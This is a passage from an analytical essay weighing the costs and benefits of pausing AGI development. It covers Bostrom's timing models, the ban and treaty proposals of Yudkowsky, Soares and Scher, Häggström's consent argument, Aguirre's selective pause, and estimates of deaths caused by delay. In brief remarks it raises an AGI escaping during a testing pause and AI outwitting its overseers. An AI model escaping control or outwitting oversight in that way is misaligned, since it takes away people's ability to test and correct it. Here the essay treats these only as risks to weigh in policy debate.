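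In Bostrom's model, if AGI is five years away and today's risk of 50 percent falls by 5 percent a year until then, the best pause after AGI arrives is 1.3 years, and the launch happens at a risk of about 20 percent. If today's risk is 20 percent instead, the best pause is about nine months.

Many of the best pauses in these scenarios last 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, which are the points where the assumed rate of safety progress drops. These durations follow from numbers that Bostrom assumed without measurements to support them. The general idea is more convincing than the exact durations, since researchers would plausibly learn more from a real system than from guessing what one will be like.

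Bostrom also considers the possibility of speeding up the development of AGI. If AGI is ten years away and today's risk of 50 percent would fall by 5 percent a year in the meantime, the best plan is to get AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. This brings the launch forward by ten years but raises the risk at launch from 16 percent to 26 percent.

That conclusion depends on two questionable assumptions. One is that developers who rushed to AGI would get the same windfall as developers who had spent ten years preparing. If good tests take years to design, rushing would waste part of the windfall. The other is that AGI can cause extinction only at launch, not while researchers are testing it. If a dangerous system could escape during the pause, reaching AGI early would be less attractive.

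The pause could also be dangerous because systems close to AGI might help people build biological weapons or set off a major war. If these dangers doubled the ordinary death rate during the pause, the best pause in the scenario with a 20 percent risk today would shrink from about nine months to less than four.

### Using safety tests to decide

A fixed launch date makes little sense if researchers learn about the danger as they go. In another version of the model, Bostrom supposes that when AGI arrives, nobody knows how risky the system is. The risk could be any of seven levels from 1 to 99 percent, all equally likely. Each time researchers lower it by another fifth, they run a test. The system fails with a probability equal to its true risk, so one with a 20 percent chance of killing everyone would pass four times out of five.

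The best plan is to launch sooner after a run of passed tests and later after failed ones. If AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5 percent a year until then, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20 percent to 17. If AGI already exists, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raises the risk at launch. The tests improve the expected outcome by less than 4 percent in every scenario. Bostrom attributes this partly to having modeled them as weak and infrequent. Better tests would presumably help more, but only if the people in charge were willing to delay the launch when a system failed.

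### People who can't afford to wait

The best launch date differs from person to person. Someone who is old or gravely ill may not live to see a safer launch, and someone living in misery has less to lose from a failed one. According to Bostrom, prioritarians, who give extra moral weight to benefits for the worse off, should therefore favor an earlier date, though he doesn't calculate how much earlier. He points out that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

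The best launch date is significantly later if a life is more or less complete at 70. On this "full cup" view, people who have reached that age gain little from living much longer, while the young could lose decades in a failed launch. Bostrom rejects this view. He thinks extra years in old age seem less valuable today because they often bring illness and loneliness, which successful AI could relieve. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that very old people want to go on living, but it doesn't show that a 500th year would be worth as much as a 50th.

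A prioritarian should also consider who would be worst off if the launch failed. A child killed at five would have had one of the shortest lives, so preventing that death deserves extra weight too.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom advises moving quickly toward AGI, then being ready to slow down before using it at full scale. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." Moving quickly shortens the period in which people die of ordinary causes, and a pause at the end comes when safety research is most productive.

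He also worries that pauses could go wrong. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people unwilling to pause again when it mattered. Research could move into secret or military projects. If hardware kept improving during the pause, AI might advance dangerously fast afterward. A temporary halt could also become permanent.

Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use its head start for extra safety work, because the pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he notes that the leading companies are only a few months apart. A government could impose a longer pause, though with a greater risk that it would last too long. He thinks a strictly enforced global ban would be especially likely to become permanent.

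Bostrom stresses that the models don't by themselves support any particular policy. His advice to slow down at the end is better supported than his advice to hurry beforehand, since it needs only the plausible assumption that researchers learn more from a late pause than from an early one. The advice to hurry depends much more on the high death rate and on a safety windfall that rushing would not reduce.

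### Other ways to live longer

DaystarEld, a commenter on the paper, objects that its main results leave out other research into extending life. If medicine could slow aging without superintelligence, people could wait for safer AI without giving up their chance of a very long life. This matters most to the young, who have the most time to wait for such treatments.

Another commenter replied that the paper does cover this possibility. Bostrom includes two tables in which the ordinary death rate drops to 1 in 1,400 as soon as AGI exists, before anyone launches it. In the scenario where AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5 percent a year until then, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3 if today's risk is 50 percent. If today's risk is 80 percent, the pause grows from 2.2 years to 7.4, or to 22 years when the discount rate is 1.5 percent instead of 3.

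Anti-aging treatments wouldn't have to exist yet to justify a longer delay. In Bostrom's example, people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90 percent within five years. It might then make sense to wait 50 years to launch AGI, because most people could expect to live that long.

DaystarEld answered that these only check what would happen if death rates fell, and that the paper never estimates how likely that is. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, but said it had been slow so far. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which is another reason to pause late rather than early. He also warned that a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could devastate civilization during a long wait, but he gave no probabilities for any of these possibilities.

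The objection is fair, because a full analysis would weight the results with and without a breakthrough by how likely the breakthrough is. But the tables suggest that this omission matters less than one might expect when the risk is moderate. Even an immediate and almost complete cure for aging lengthens the pause by only about six months if today's risk is 20 percent and the discount rate is 3 percent.

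### Outcomes worse than death

In all of these models, the worst result of a launch is that everyone dies. A commenter on Bostrom's paper argued that some outcomes would be worse, such as AI obeying a small group of powerful people who use it to keep everyone else in permanent servitude.

Another commenter replied that powerful people would have no economic reason to enslave anyone once machines did every job better. This commenter thought most of them are selfish rather than cruel, and would help the poor if it cost them almost nothing. The first commenter answered that people also seek power because they enjoy dominating others, and that this has often ended badly. The economic argument is good, but it rules out only one motive for mistreating people.

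A simple addition to the launch-or-never model shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a launch also has a probability s of leading to 1,400 years of misery, each as bad as a year of good life is good. Launching then raises expected well-being when

(1 − x − s) × 1,400 − s × 1,400 > 40, or x + 2s < 97.1%.

Each percentage point of this risk counts as much as two points of extinction risk, and more for anyone who thinks preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness. A small risk would change the threshold only slightly, but a large one could reverse the decision.

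The omission also weakens Bostrom's side remark that people could tolerate an even higher probability of misaligned superintelligence (AI whose goals conflict with human interests) than of extinction, since such an AI might not kill everyone. The remark is true only if the survivors would have lives worth living.

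## The case for accepting delay to lower the risk of extinction

Bostrom's 2026 models include only people alive now, but two decades earlier he counted everyone who might ever live and concluded that even an extremely long delay is worthwhile if it makes extinction slightly less likely. Other supporters of delay don't rely on future generations. Some argue that rushing would kill the people accelerationists hope to save, and others argue that nobody may risk everyone's lives without asking them.

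### Counting everyone who might ever live

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many potential lives are lost because humanity has not yet settled space. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, contains about 10^13 stars. If 10 billion people could live around each star, the supercluster would hold 10^23 people at a time. If each person lived for a century, or about 3 billion seconds, roughly 30 trillion people would be born every second. Bostrom's own figure is more than ten trillion potential lives lost for each second of delay.

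The figure is far higher if minds could run on computers. Bostrom used an estimate that a computer built around a star could perform 10^42 operations per second, and assumed that a human mind requires 10^17. Computers across the supercluster could then run 10^38 minds at once, and each second of delay would mean about 10^29 fewer lives.

Bostrom concluded that lowering the risk of extinction matters more than speed, although these numbers seem at first to favor the fastest possible progress. Galaxies last for billions of years, but people can realistically change the date of settlement only by years or decades. A delay therefore loses only a tiny fraction of the future that extinction would lose entirely.

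Suppose that a civilization in space could last until a fixed date T years from now, and that humanity has a probability S of surviving to found it. A delay of d years that raises this probability by Δ breaks even when

(S + Δ) × (T − d) = S × T, or d = T × Δ/(S + Δ).

If T is a billion years and Δ is one percentage point, d is 10 million years when the delay makes survival certain, and 20 million when it raises the chance of survival to 50 percent. This is why Bostrom could write that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. The number of people around each star cancels out, so someone who finds 10^23 absurdly high can still accept the result.

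The argument also holds without space settlement. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström cites a later and more modest estimate by Bostrom of 10^16 future people on Earth alone. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would then save 100 trillion lives in expectation, about 160,000 times the 620 million people who would die during a ten-year pause. The comparison matters only to people who think that future lives count.

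*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* cites the philosopher Toby Ord's proposal for a "long reflection" before irreversible projects such as AGI, and William MacAskill's suggestion that it might last "a million years."

A long delay makes sense only if nothing else is likely to destroy humanity in the meantime. If other dangers have a 0.1 percent chance of doing so each year, waiting ten years cancels out a reduction of about one percentage point in the risk of extinction from AI. On this view, the lost time itself hardly matters, so the practical limit on a delay comes from the risk of wars, pandemics and other disasters.

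Bostrom's exchange rate also depends on counting a life in a billion years as much as one today. The loss from delay would still be enormous with some discounting of the future, as he says, but even a discount rate of 1 percent a year would reduce the acceptable delay from over 10 million years to one or two years, unless the chance of survival is well below half.

Häggström has a different worry, that calculations with such large numbers would rule out everyday actions. On Bostrom's highest estimates, an action with a 10^−30 chance of ending humanity still has an expected death toll in the trillions. Häggström thinks crossing a street is more likely than that to set off a global catastrophe, so anyone who took the calculations literally could never cross one. But this objection concerns minute probabilities, so it has little force against someone who believes a pause would lower extinction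 risk by whole percentage points.

The case for delay is much weaker on a person-affecting view, as Bostrom conceded in 2003. Extinction would then be bad mainly because it would take about 40 years of life from each of the 6 billion people alive at the time. He called this a large disaster, but roughly comparable to world poverty, hunger and disease. Reducing existential risk would still be very important, but it would not outweigh everything else.

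Bostrom then considered whether some people already alive might survive long enough to benefit from space settlement, perhaps living for billions of years. He thought it unwise to put the chance below 1 percent. These people would need humanity to avoid extinction and life-extending technology to arrive before they died of old age. Bostrom concluded that someone who counts all future lives should always choose safety over speed, but someone with a person-affecting view has to balance the two. His 2026 models do that balancing, so they don't contradict the earlier paper.

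### If rushing would kill everyone anyway

Häggström now regards the argument about future generations as an impractical detour. He sees no need to discuss people a million years from now when AI might kill everyone by 2030.

Yudkowsky and Soares hold that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. They think this partly because of how developers make AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) explains that an automated training process adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers or more, which together determine how a system behaves. Nobody can edit those numbers by hand to give the system a particular goal, or predict with confidence how it will act in situations unlike its training.

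In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky, writing for himself and Soares, accepts that AI could speed up cures for cancer, heart disease and the diseases of aging. He says delay would therefore lead to more deaths, except that "superintelligence kills exactly the same people." He thinks it would be a great tragedy if humanity never created minds smarter than its own, but he doesn't think humanity has to choose between creating them now and never creating them.

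During a ban, Yudkowsky wants researchers to continue working on gene therapy, cancer vaccines and other treatments, using narrow AI systems where they help. He also recommends preserving the brains of people who die, so that later medicine might revive them. He argues that an AI able to make people immortal could almost surely restore a well-preserved brain. If so, people preserved during a delay could be revived after it. But nobody has ever revived a preserved person, and hardly any of the people who die each year have access to the procedure. Ordinary medical research gives much stronger reason to expect that some of the sick would survive a ban.

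### What a ban would involve

*But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, on the book's website, proposes that the ban stop anyone from owning more than about eight unmonitored H100s, which are powerful AI chips made by Nvidia. It also calls for a ban on research into better AI methods. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people would lose something, but they would rather set the limit too low than risk setting it too high.

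Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, have drafted a treaty along these lines. The United States and China would lead a coalition to stop AI from advancing toward superintelligence. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 computing operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. Developers would need approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations. People could keep using existing AI, and companies could keep developing specialized systems such as self-driving cars.

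The research ban matters because better methods reduce the computing that developers need. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After ten years at that pace, developers would need about 1/60,000 as much, and inspectors would have to watch far smaller groups of chips.

The treaty's drafters admit that it would mean forgoing beneficial AI, impose costs on industry and give governments powers they could abuse. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short, so they want to prepare for a halt lasting decades. Countries might lift the halt once researchers had spent years successfully solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and agreed on methods that would work for superintelligence.

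Yudkowsky and Soares don't want a permanent ban, and doubt that one could last. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?* proposes using the delay to make human researchers much more intelligent through biotechnology, so that they could build superintelligence safely on the first attempt. If this meant genetically altering embryos, the technique would take time to develop, and the children would then need about two decades to grow up.

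### The deaths during a long ban

If Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong about the risk, a ban lasting decades would allow a great many deaths and much suffering that earlier AI might have prevented. The table applies the arithmetic used for Barnett's trade-offs to show how many percentage points a ban must cut from extinction risk to break even.

| Length of ban | Deaths during the ban | Break-even if AI would prevent all deaths | If it would prevent half | If it would prevent one in ten |
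|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 620 million | 7.5 points | 3.8 points | 0.8 points |
| 20 years | 1.2 billion | 15 points | 7.5 points | 1.5 points |
| 30 years | 1.9 billion | 23 points | 11 points | 2.3 points |

If extinction is almost certain without a ban, a ban that halved the risk would easily be worthwhile in every case. In Bostrom's basic model, it is likewise best never to launch if a launch has a 99 percent chance of killing everyone and research can't lower that risk, because it is above the model's 97 percent threshold. If the risk falls by 1 percent a year, the best wait is 35.5 years. Bostrom's disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares about what is best for people alive today is therefore mostly about how dangerous superintelligence is and how fast research could make it safer.

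The choice is harder if the risk is about 10 percent. Scher and colleagues consider even that unacceptable, and point out that governments take strict precautions against much smaller and less likely disasters, such as those in the nuclear industry. But delaying AI could leave millions of people without a cure, which delaying a nuclear plant usually doesn't. Eliminating a 10 percent risk would justify a 20-year ban if AI would prevent half of all deaths, but not if it would prevent all of them. Someone who counts only living people and puts the risk at 10 percent therefore has a much better case for a short pause than for a ban of several decades.

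The claim that extinction is nearly certain is also the most disputed part of the argument. A review in Lawfare calls the book's central thesis unproven, because nobody has settled how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could overthrow humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, 38 percent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Many researchers are evidently worried, but they are far from agreeing that everyone would die.

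### Gambling with other people's lives

Yudkowsky notes that, as far as he knows, nobody has asked sick people whether they would endanger their families for the chance of a cure, and nobody has asked the families either. Häggström develops this point into an argument that doesn't require extinction to be likely.

Häggström imagines a taxi approaching a drawbridge that has begun to open. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent risk of killing the passenger and two close relatives. Any sensible passenger would refuse. He argues that AI companies have an even stronger duty to hold back, since they put billions of people at risk, can't estimate the danger reliably and haven't asked their permission.

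The taxi comparison is persuasive that people should be asked before someone risks their lives, but less persuasive about what they would say. The jump saves only five minutes, while successful AI might give people decades of life. If one passenger were having a heart attack on the way to a hospital, five minutes could matter enormously, and the people in the taxi might disagree about whether to jump.

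Häggström cites the first nuclear test, in July 1945, as a precedent. Physicists on the Manhattan Project had considered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought it very unlikely, but in a report dated 1946 they still described further work on the question as "highly desirable." The atmosphere could not in fact have ignited, but Häggström objects that the people in charge went ahead without knowing this for certain.

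Häggström also distrusts the idea that each person can simply choose an acceptable level of risk. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has put his limit at 2 percent, partly because he hopes AI would protect humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a limit separately to each new model, because if every release carried a 2 percent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

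Medical ethics requires a patient's informed consent, but Häggström doubts that this rule can work for technologies that affect everyone. One refusal would stop a project if each person had a veto, but without vetoes some people would bear the risk against their will. He therefore asks for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In his 2026 response to Bostrom, Häggström says that companies should get the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence.

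One reply is that people who are dying now, such as a woman with cancer, never agreed to let a government postpone their cures either. Häggström could answer that delay leaves her with a danger she already faced, while launching advanced AI exposes everyone to a new one. This is a real difference, but an enforced pause also stops other people from helping her.

A stronger answer is that voters can reverse a pause but not an extinction. That still doesn't help a patient who dies before the pause ends. Only about one person in 130 dies each year, so people who can't wait would have little influence in a worldwide vote. Majority consent would make the decision more legitimate without making it fair to everyone.

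A long ban should meet the same standard. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would begin with a governing council of only the United States and China, so most of humanity would have no direct say in the delay.

### What the public says

Late in 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and scientific agreement that it would be safe. The public seems reluctant, at least in the United States. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64 percent of 2,000 American adults surveyed said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 percent wanted it as quickly as possible. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI,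 so its choice of questions deserves some caution.

An Economist/YouGov poll also found that 71 percent of Americans thought AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). About 51 percent were pessimistic about its effects on society and 25 percent were optimistic.

These results make it hard to claim that Americans have consented to a race toward superintelligence. They are weaker evidence that people would accept a delay if it meant more deaths and suffering. Waiting for proof of safety sounds attractive when respondents aren't told how long proof might take or how many people might die in the meantime. Many people who think AI is moving too fast may be worried about jobs rather than extinction. Americans are only about 4 percent of the world's population, so Häggström's majority would have to come mostly from elsewhere.

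It is also unclear how many people want the very long lives that Bostrom expects from superintelligence. Pew Research Center's *Living to 120 and Beyond* asked 2,012 American adults in 2013 about treatments that would slow aging and let people live to at least 120. Of those surveyed, 56 percent would not want the treatments themselves, although 68 percent thought most other people would. Fifty-one percent expected such long lives to be bad for society, while 41 percent expected them to be good. The median ideal lifespan was 90 years, about 11 more than American life expectancy at the time, and only 9 percent wanted to live past 100.

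Taken literally, these preferences would greatly reduce the risk worth accepting. If superintelligence added 11 years to the 40 that the average person has left, launching it immediately rather than never would raise life expectancy only if extinction risk were below 22 percent, instead of Bostrom's threshold of 97 percent.

But the answers may not predict what people would choose if the treatments existed. The survey is old, and over half of respondents had heard nothing about the subject before. Pew deliberately left it vague how healthy a 120-year-old would be, so some respondents may have imagined decades of frailty. Two-thirds expected that only the wealthy would have access. Respondents viewed medical progress in general much more favorably, and 63 percent considered it good. Most people who die each year are younger than 90, so even someone who doesn't hope to live past 90 has reason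 to want many of the cures that a delay might postpone.

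## The case for slowing only the most capable systems

A pause need not delay every benefit of AI. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, wants to stop work on AGI and superintelligence but keep building other kinds of AI. If these other systems can deliver most of the cures and growth people hope for, this pause would lead to far fewer deaths than delaying all AI.

Aguirre would rule out systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable all at once. A program that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor especially capable, while AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is very capable but narrow. He calls systems that stay under human control "Tool AI," and thinks those with two of the three properties are useful but need careful management. In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, he writes that by stopping short of combining all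 three "we may lose surprisingly little." He accepts that curing all diseases would take longer, and counts this as a real loss.

The number of deaths caused by pausing only the most capable systems depends on how many deaths those systems alone could prevent. Suppose advanced AI would prevent one death in ten, or about 6 million a year. If other AI could prevent four-fifths of those deaths, a one-year pause would lead to about 1.2 million deaths, and the break-even risk reduction would fall from 0.08 percentage points to 0.015. The four-fifths is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real fraction.

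### What different pauses would forgo

People use "pause" for policies that would affect patients very differently.

| Policy | What people would keep | What they would forgo |
|---|---|---|
| Brief wait before each release | All existing AI, and new models after the wait | A few months' use of each new model |
| Halt to larger training runs | Existing models, cheaper versions of them, and specialized tools | Anything that needs more capable general models |
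| Halt to deployment | AI already in use, unless the halt covers that too | New models and products, including medical ones |
| Ban on all AI research | AI already in use | Better models, new specialized tools and many cost reductions |

Brief waits before release cause little overall delay if developers keep working during them. With three-month waits, for example, users would get every model three months late, but the delays wouldn't add up. If developers had to stop work each time, ten such waits would put them two and a half years behind.

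AI could still improve a lot under a halt to larger training runs. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a task that costs $100 today would cost about $8 in a year and 60 cents in two. Some of this drop in cost probably comes from research into better methods, so a ban on all AI research would slow it.

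A halt to deployment, such as Bostrom's late pause, could do the most immediate harm, because AI helps patients only when someone uses it. But if research continued during the halt, people might catch up quickly once it ended.

It may be hard to slow general systems without affecting specialized ones. A cap on the supply of AI chips would also make robots and medical tools more expensive to develop. Keep The Future Human predicts that companies will respond to limits on computing by making smaller systems better and more specialized. wolajacy fears that investment would not recover from a pause. That seems too pessimistic about medical tools that already have paying customers, but investors betting on AGI wouldn't necessarily move their money into protein research.

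### Specialized tools and unused models

The best-known specialized tool is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Guy Raveh, replying to Barnett in February 2026, wrote that most scientific advances from AI seemed so far to have come from biological tools like this one, while large language models, the general systems behind chatbots, had caused most of the worry. He concluded that society could speed up the biological tools and slow down the language models. Aguirre likewise argues that medicine already has millions of talented researchers, who need powerful tools more than they need a data center full of digital geniuses.

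General models already released may also have much unused potential. In *Looking Ahead to 2026*, Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella describes a "model overhang", in which AI's abilities are growing faster than people's ability to use them. Nisan Stiennon, a former OpenAI employee, considers the AI of January 2026 powerful enough to greatly transform the economy (*Algorithms used to align AIs with their human principals don’t work 100%*, 2026). Guthmann suggested that current tools might already find valuable new uses for existing drugs by searching the medical literature, and he doubted that basic primary care in poor countries needs a much smarter model.

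The supply of computing would allow much wider use. Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million copies of a frontier model at once as agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves). This evidence doesn't measure how many lives existing models could save, and Nadella's company profits when people use more AI. Still, doctors and researchers would be unlikely to run out of new things to try during a pause of a year or two.

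A pause that causes few deaths at first could still cause many later, perhaps in the 2040s. If more capable systems would eventually cure aging, pausing them for a year could delay the cure by a year, however much people used older models in the meantime. The long-run toll would be small only if something other than AI's abilities were holding back the cure.

### Whether adoption limits the benefits

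In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They distinguish inventing better AI methods from developing useful products, and both from adoption, when people and organizations change how they work. They expect the effects on the economy and society to take decades, even though methods can improve very fast.

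Their main historical example is the electrification of factories. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little to raise measured productivity. Factory owners gained much from it only after they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organized workers. Generative AI seemed to spread quickly by comparison, with 40 percent of American adults using it in August 2024, but its use accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

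Adoption is even slower where mistakes can kill. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had looked accurate in internal tests, but in use it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is of little help to a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the infection.

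If testing and adoption are the bottleneck, a pause in AI development might delay very little. Suppose AI has already suggested enough promising drugs to keep every trial center busy for five years. If discovery stopped for a year, the queue would shrink to four years' worth, but no patient would wait longer for a drug. This holds only if the drugs not yet discovered are no better than the ones already waiting. A much better drug would go to the front of the queue, so people would die if its discovery were delayed.

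More capable AI might also speed up drug testing. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, complain that people often point to slow clinical trials and end the conversation there. They want to know how to make testing faster, including what prevents researchers from doing more of it by computer simulation. Some of the answers will be changes to regulation, which a pause wouldn't prevent, but others may need better AI models.

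Sometimes people don't use capable models only because the product is badly designed. In a 2025 guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor note that OpenAI's "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, had been available for almost a year while fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users tried them on any given day. Use rose dramatically when OpenAI made ChatGPT choose the model automatically. A halt to larger training runs would allow that kind of improvement, but a halt to deployment would not. The usage figures are old for such a fast-moving technology, so they are better evidence that capable models can go unused than of how much people use them now.

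Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a pause. They believe that AI does both good and harm mainly when people deploy it, so slow adoption limits the dangers as well as the benefits and gives society time to respond. Kapoor and colleagues criticize opponents of the AI industry for concentrating on slowing the growth of AI's abilities. Someone who uses the slow-adoption argument to show that a pause would do little harm therefore needs a separate reason to think it would achieve much. Yudkowsky and Soares have one, because they fear that a superintelligence could kill everyone even if hospitals and factories hadn't adopted it.

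The comparison with electricity could also fail. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) defends it "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance of reaching that point by 2028 at 60 percent, according to *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026). Narayanan thinks that even then, no single laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. If he is wrong, pausing the most capable systems would mean giving up much larger benefits, but there would also be stronger reasons to fear them.

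### Barnett's reply

Barnett thinks the idea of speeding up medical AI while slowing general AI rests on a mistake about how medicine advances. In *Medical AI isn't the bottleneck to medical progress*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that the main obstacle is the state of the world economy, not a shortage of medical research. They say the economy is too small and lacks the industries that radically better treatments would need.

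Their main example is again the MRI scanner, which depended on other technology besides liquid helium, most of it from outside medicine. The scanner has to detect faint radio signals from protons in the body, and the electronics for this were very primitive before the 1940s. Turning those signals into pictures takes a fast computer, and affordable ones arrived only in the 1970s.

Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, but it had little use outside the laboratory until the Second World War. Engineers then learned to produce it in bulk, using expertise gained from making explosives, aviation fuel and rubber on a large scale. Similarly, companies developed refrigeration for food, and health services later used it to keep vaccines cold.

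Barnett and his co-authors expect future treatments to depend on other industries in the same way. They think extending human life beyond 120 years will require technologies such as molecular machines that repair cells, or ways of regrowing whole tissues. Other industries will have to supply the materials, make the parts with extreme precision, build the facilities and check the quality. AI that only does medical research would therefore be "necessary but insufficient." General-purpose agents could do all these jobs and also enlarge the wider economy that medicine relies on.

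Barnett and Ege Erdil give the economic basis for this view in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. US output per hour worked grew by about 1.9 percent a year from 1988 to 2022. They estimate that public and private research and development contributed 0.4 percentage points of this, or about a fifth. About half came from giving workers more equipment and other capital.

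They also reviewed 14 tasks that make up a medical scientist's job and judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for only six. Among the five most important tasks, it was enough for one. The others include preparing tissue samples, handling toxic materials and directing studies. An AI able to do the whole job could probably do most other jobs too, so they expect AI to automate much of the economy before it takes over research.

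Barnett's main objection to a selective pause is that the agents that would speed up progress most, those that can act independently across many kinds of work, are also the ones people fear. In his reply to Raveh, he wrote that "their utility is precisely what makes them risky." Aguirre draws his line around almost the same combination of abilities, so the two men largely agree about which systems a pause would give up, but disagree about how much people would lose without them.

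The history is convincing about revolutionary treatments but less so about ordinary ones, because factories can already make many drugs and vaccines, and cheap existing measures would prevent most child deaths. Penicillin also shows that governments can deliberately build a missing industry without AI. The one-fifth figure measures economic output rather than health, and a vaccine that costs a few dollars may save a child's life while barely affecting productivity.

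Barnett and his co-authors also wrote that scaling up the AI of August 2025 would bring only "incremental improvements," because it was too unreliable, too narrow and poor at long tasks. General models have improved a great deal since then, so a pause today would leave people with much more useful systems than a pause in 2025 would have. (Their company, Mechanize, builds training environments for AI that automates software engineering, which gives it a commercial interest in general-purpose agents.)

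AI's usefulness and danger may be linked but rise at different rates. The danger may increase sharply once AI can outwit the people overseeing it, though nobody knows whether there is such a point or where it is. If there is, a pause just short of it could avoid most of the risk while keeping most of the benefits. But if usefulness also jumps there, because agents can then run whole industries without help, Barnett is right that a pause would give up the most valuable benefits.

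Aguirre also argues that if AGI offers something no tool can provide, the world can wait until it is safe and "almost everyone" will still benefit. That is true of a short wait, since fewer than one person in a hundred dies each year. It is less true of a ten-year wait, during which nearly 8 percent of people would die, and it would be false of a 50-year wait, because most of today's adults would die before it ended.

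### Evidence that could decide between them

The case depends partly on whether specialized or general AI produces the important results. Raveh's description fits biology reasonably well, since AlphaFold is specialized, but it doesn't fit computing, where general models produced the rapid advances of 2026 in software engineering and AI research. However, when Kapoor and colleagues tested whether frontier agents could carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents produced. The computing examples don't show which kind of AI would do more for patients.

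Sorting results by whether they came from a general or a specialised system will also become harder as the two are used together. A general agent might choose a protein to study, run AlphaFold on it and then plan the experiment. A more useful test would be whether the researchers could have got the same result with the best general model of a year earlier. If they usually could, a one-year halt to larger training runs would have delayed few discoveries.

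It would also help to know what delays promising treatments. If most are waiting for trials or approval, Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the bottleneck, and reforming those processes would save more lives than a better model. If most are waiting for materials or machines that no industry can yet supply, that supports Barnett's argument.

Epoch AI also published a testable prediction by Erdil and Barnett, who expect AI to displace workers on a large scale, in several disruptive waves, before it brings explosive medical progress. If specialized tools led to major cures while most people's jobs stayed much the same, that would be strong evidence for a selective pause. If medicine improved only slowly despite excellent tools, then sped up as general agents took over work in factories and offices, a pause on those agents would look much more harmful.

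## How many deaths a year of delay would cause

The crude method of estimating the toll of a delay multiplies its length by baseline deaths, which gives 62 million for a year.

That figure is an upper limit, since even an AI that prevented every murder, drowning and death in war couldn't save more people than would otherwise die. A year of delay could cause more deaths than that only if AI would have prevented deaths not counted in the baseline, such as those from a new pandemic.

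The crude method is also wrong about who dies and when. Bostrom doubts that systems just short of AGI would cut death rates quickly, because new medicines need trials and then time to reach most of the world's patients. Most people who die during a pause would therefore have died anyway. A pause mainly harms people who die years later because it delayed a treatment that would otherwise have reached them in time.

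### Counting only the deaths AI would prevent

Let D be the number of deaths in a year and F the preventable share. Treatments spread gradually, so let f(t) be the share of deaths that AI prevents in year t, which starts at zero and rises to F. If AI comes a year late, the share in year t is only what it would have been the year before, f(t − 1). The extra deaths in year t are then

D × [f(t) − f(t − 1)].

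When one adds up all the years, every value of f between zero and F appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these values cancel. What remains is

total extra deaths from a one-year delay = F × D.

Suppose AI would eventually prevent 30 percent of deaths, and its treatments start saving lives in 2035 and take ten years to reach everyone they can help. The table gives figures for selected years, in millions of deaths.

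| Year | Deaths prevented without the delay | Deaths prevented with the delay | Extra deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2034 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2035 | 1.86 | 0 | 1.86 |
| 2036 | 3.72 | 1.86 | 1.86 |
| 2040 | 11.16 | 9.30 | 1.86 |
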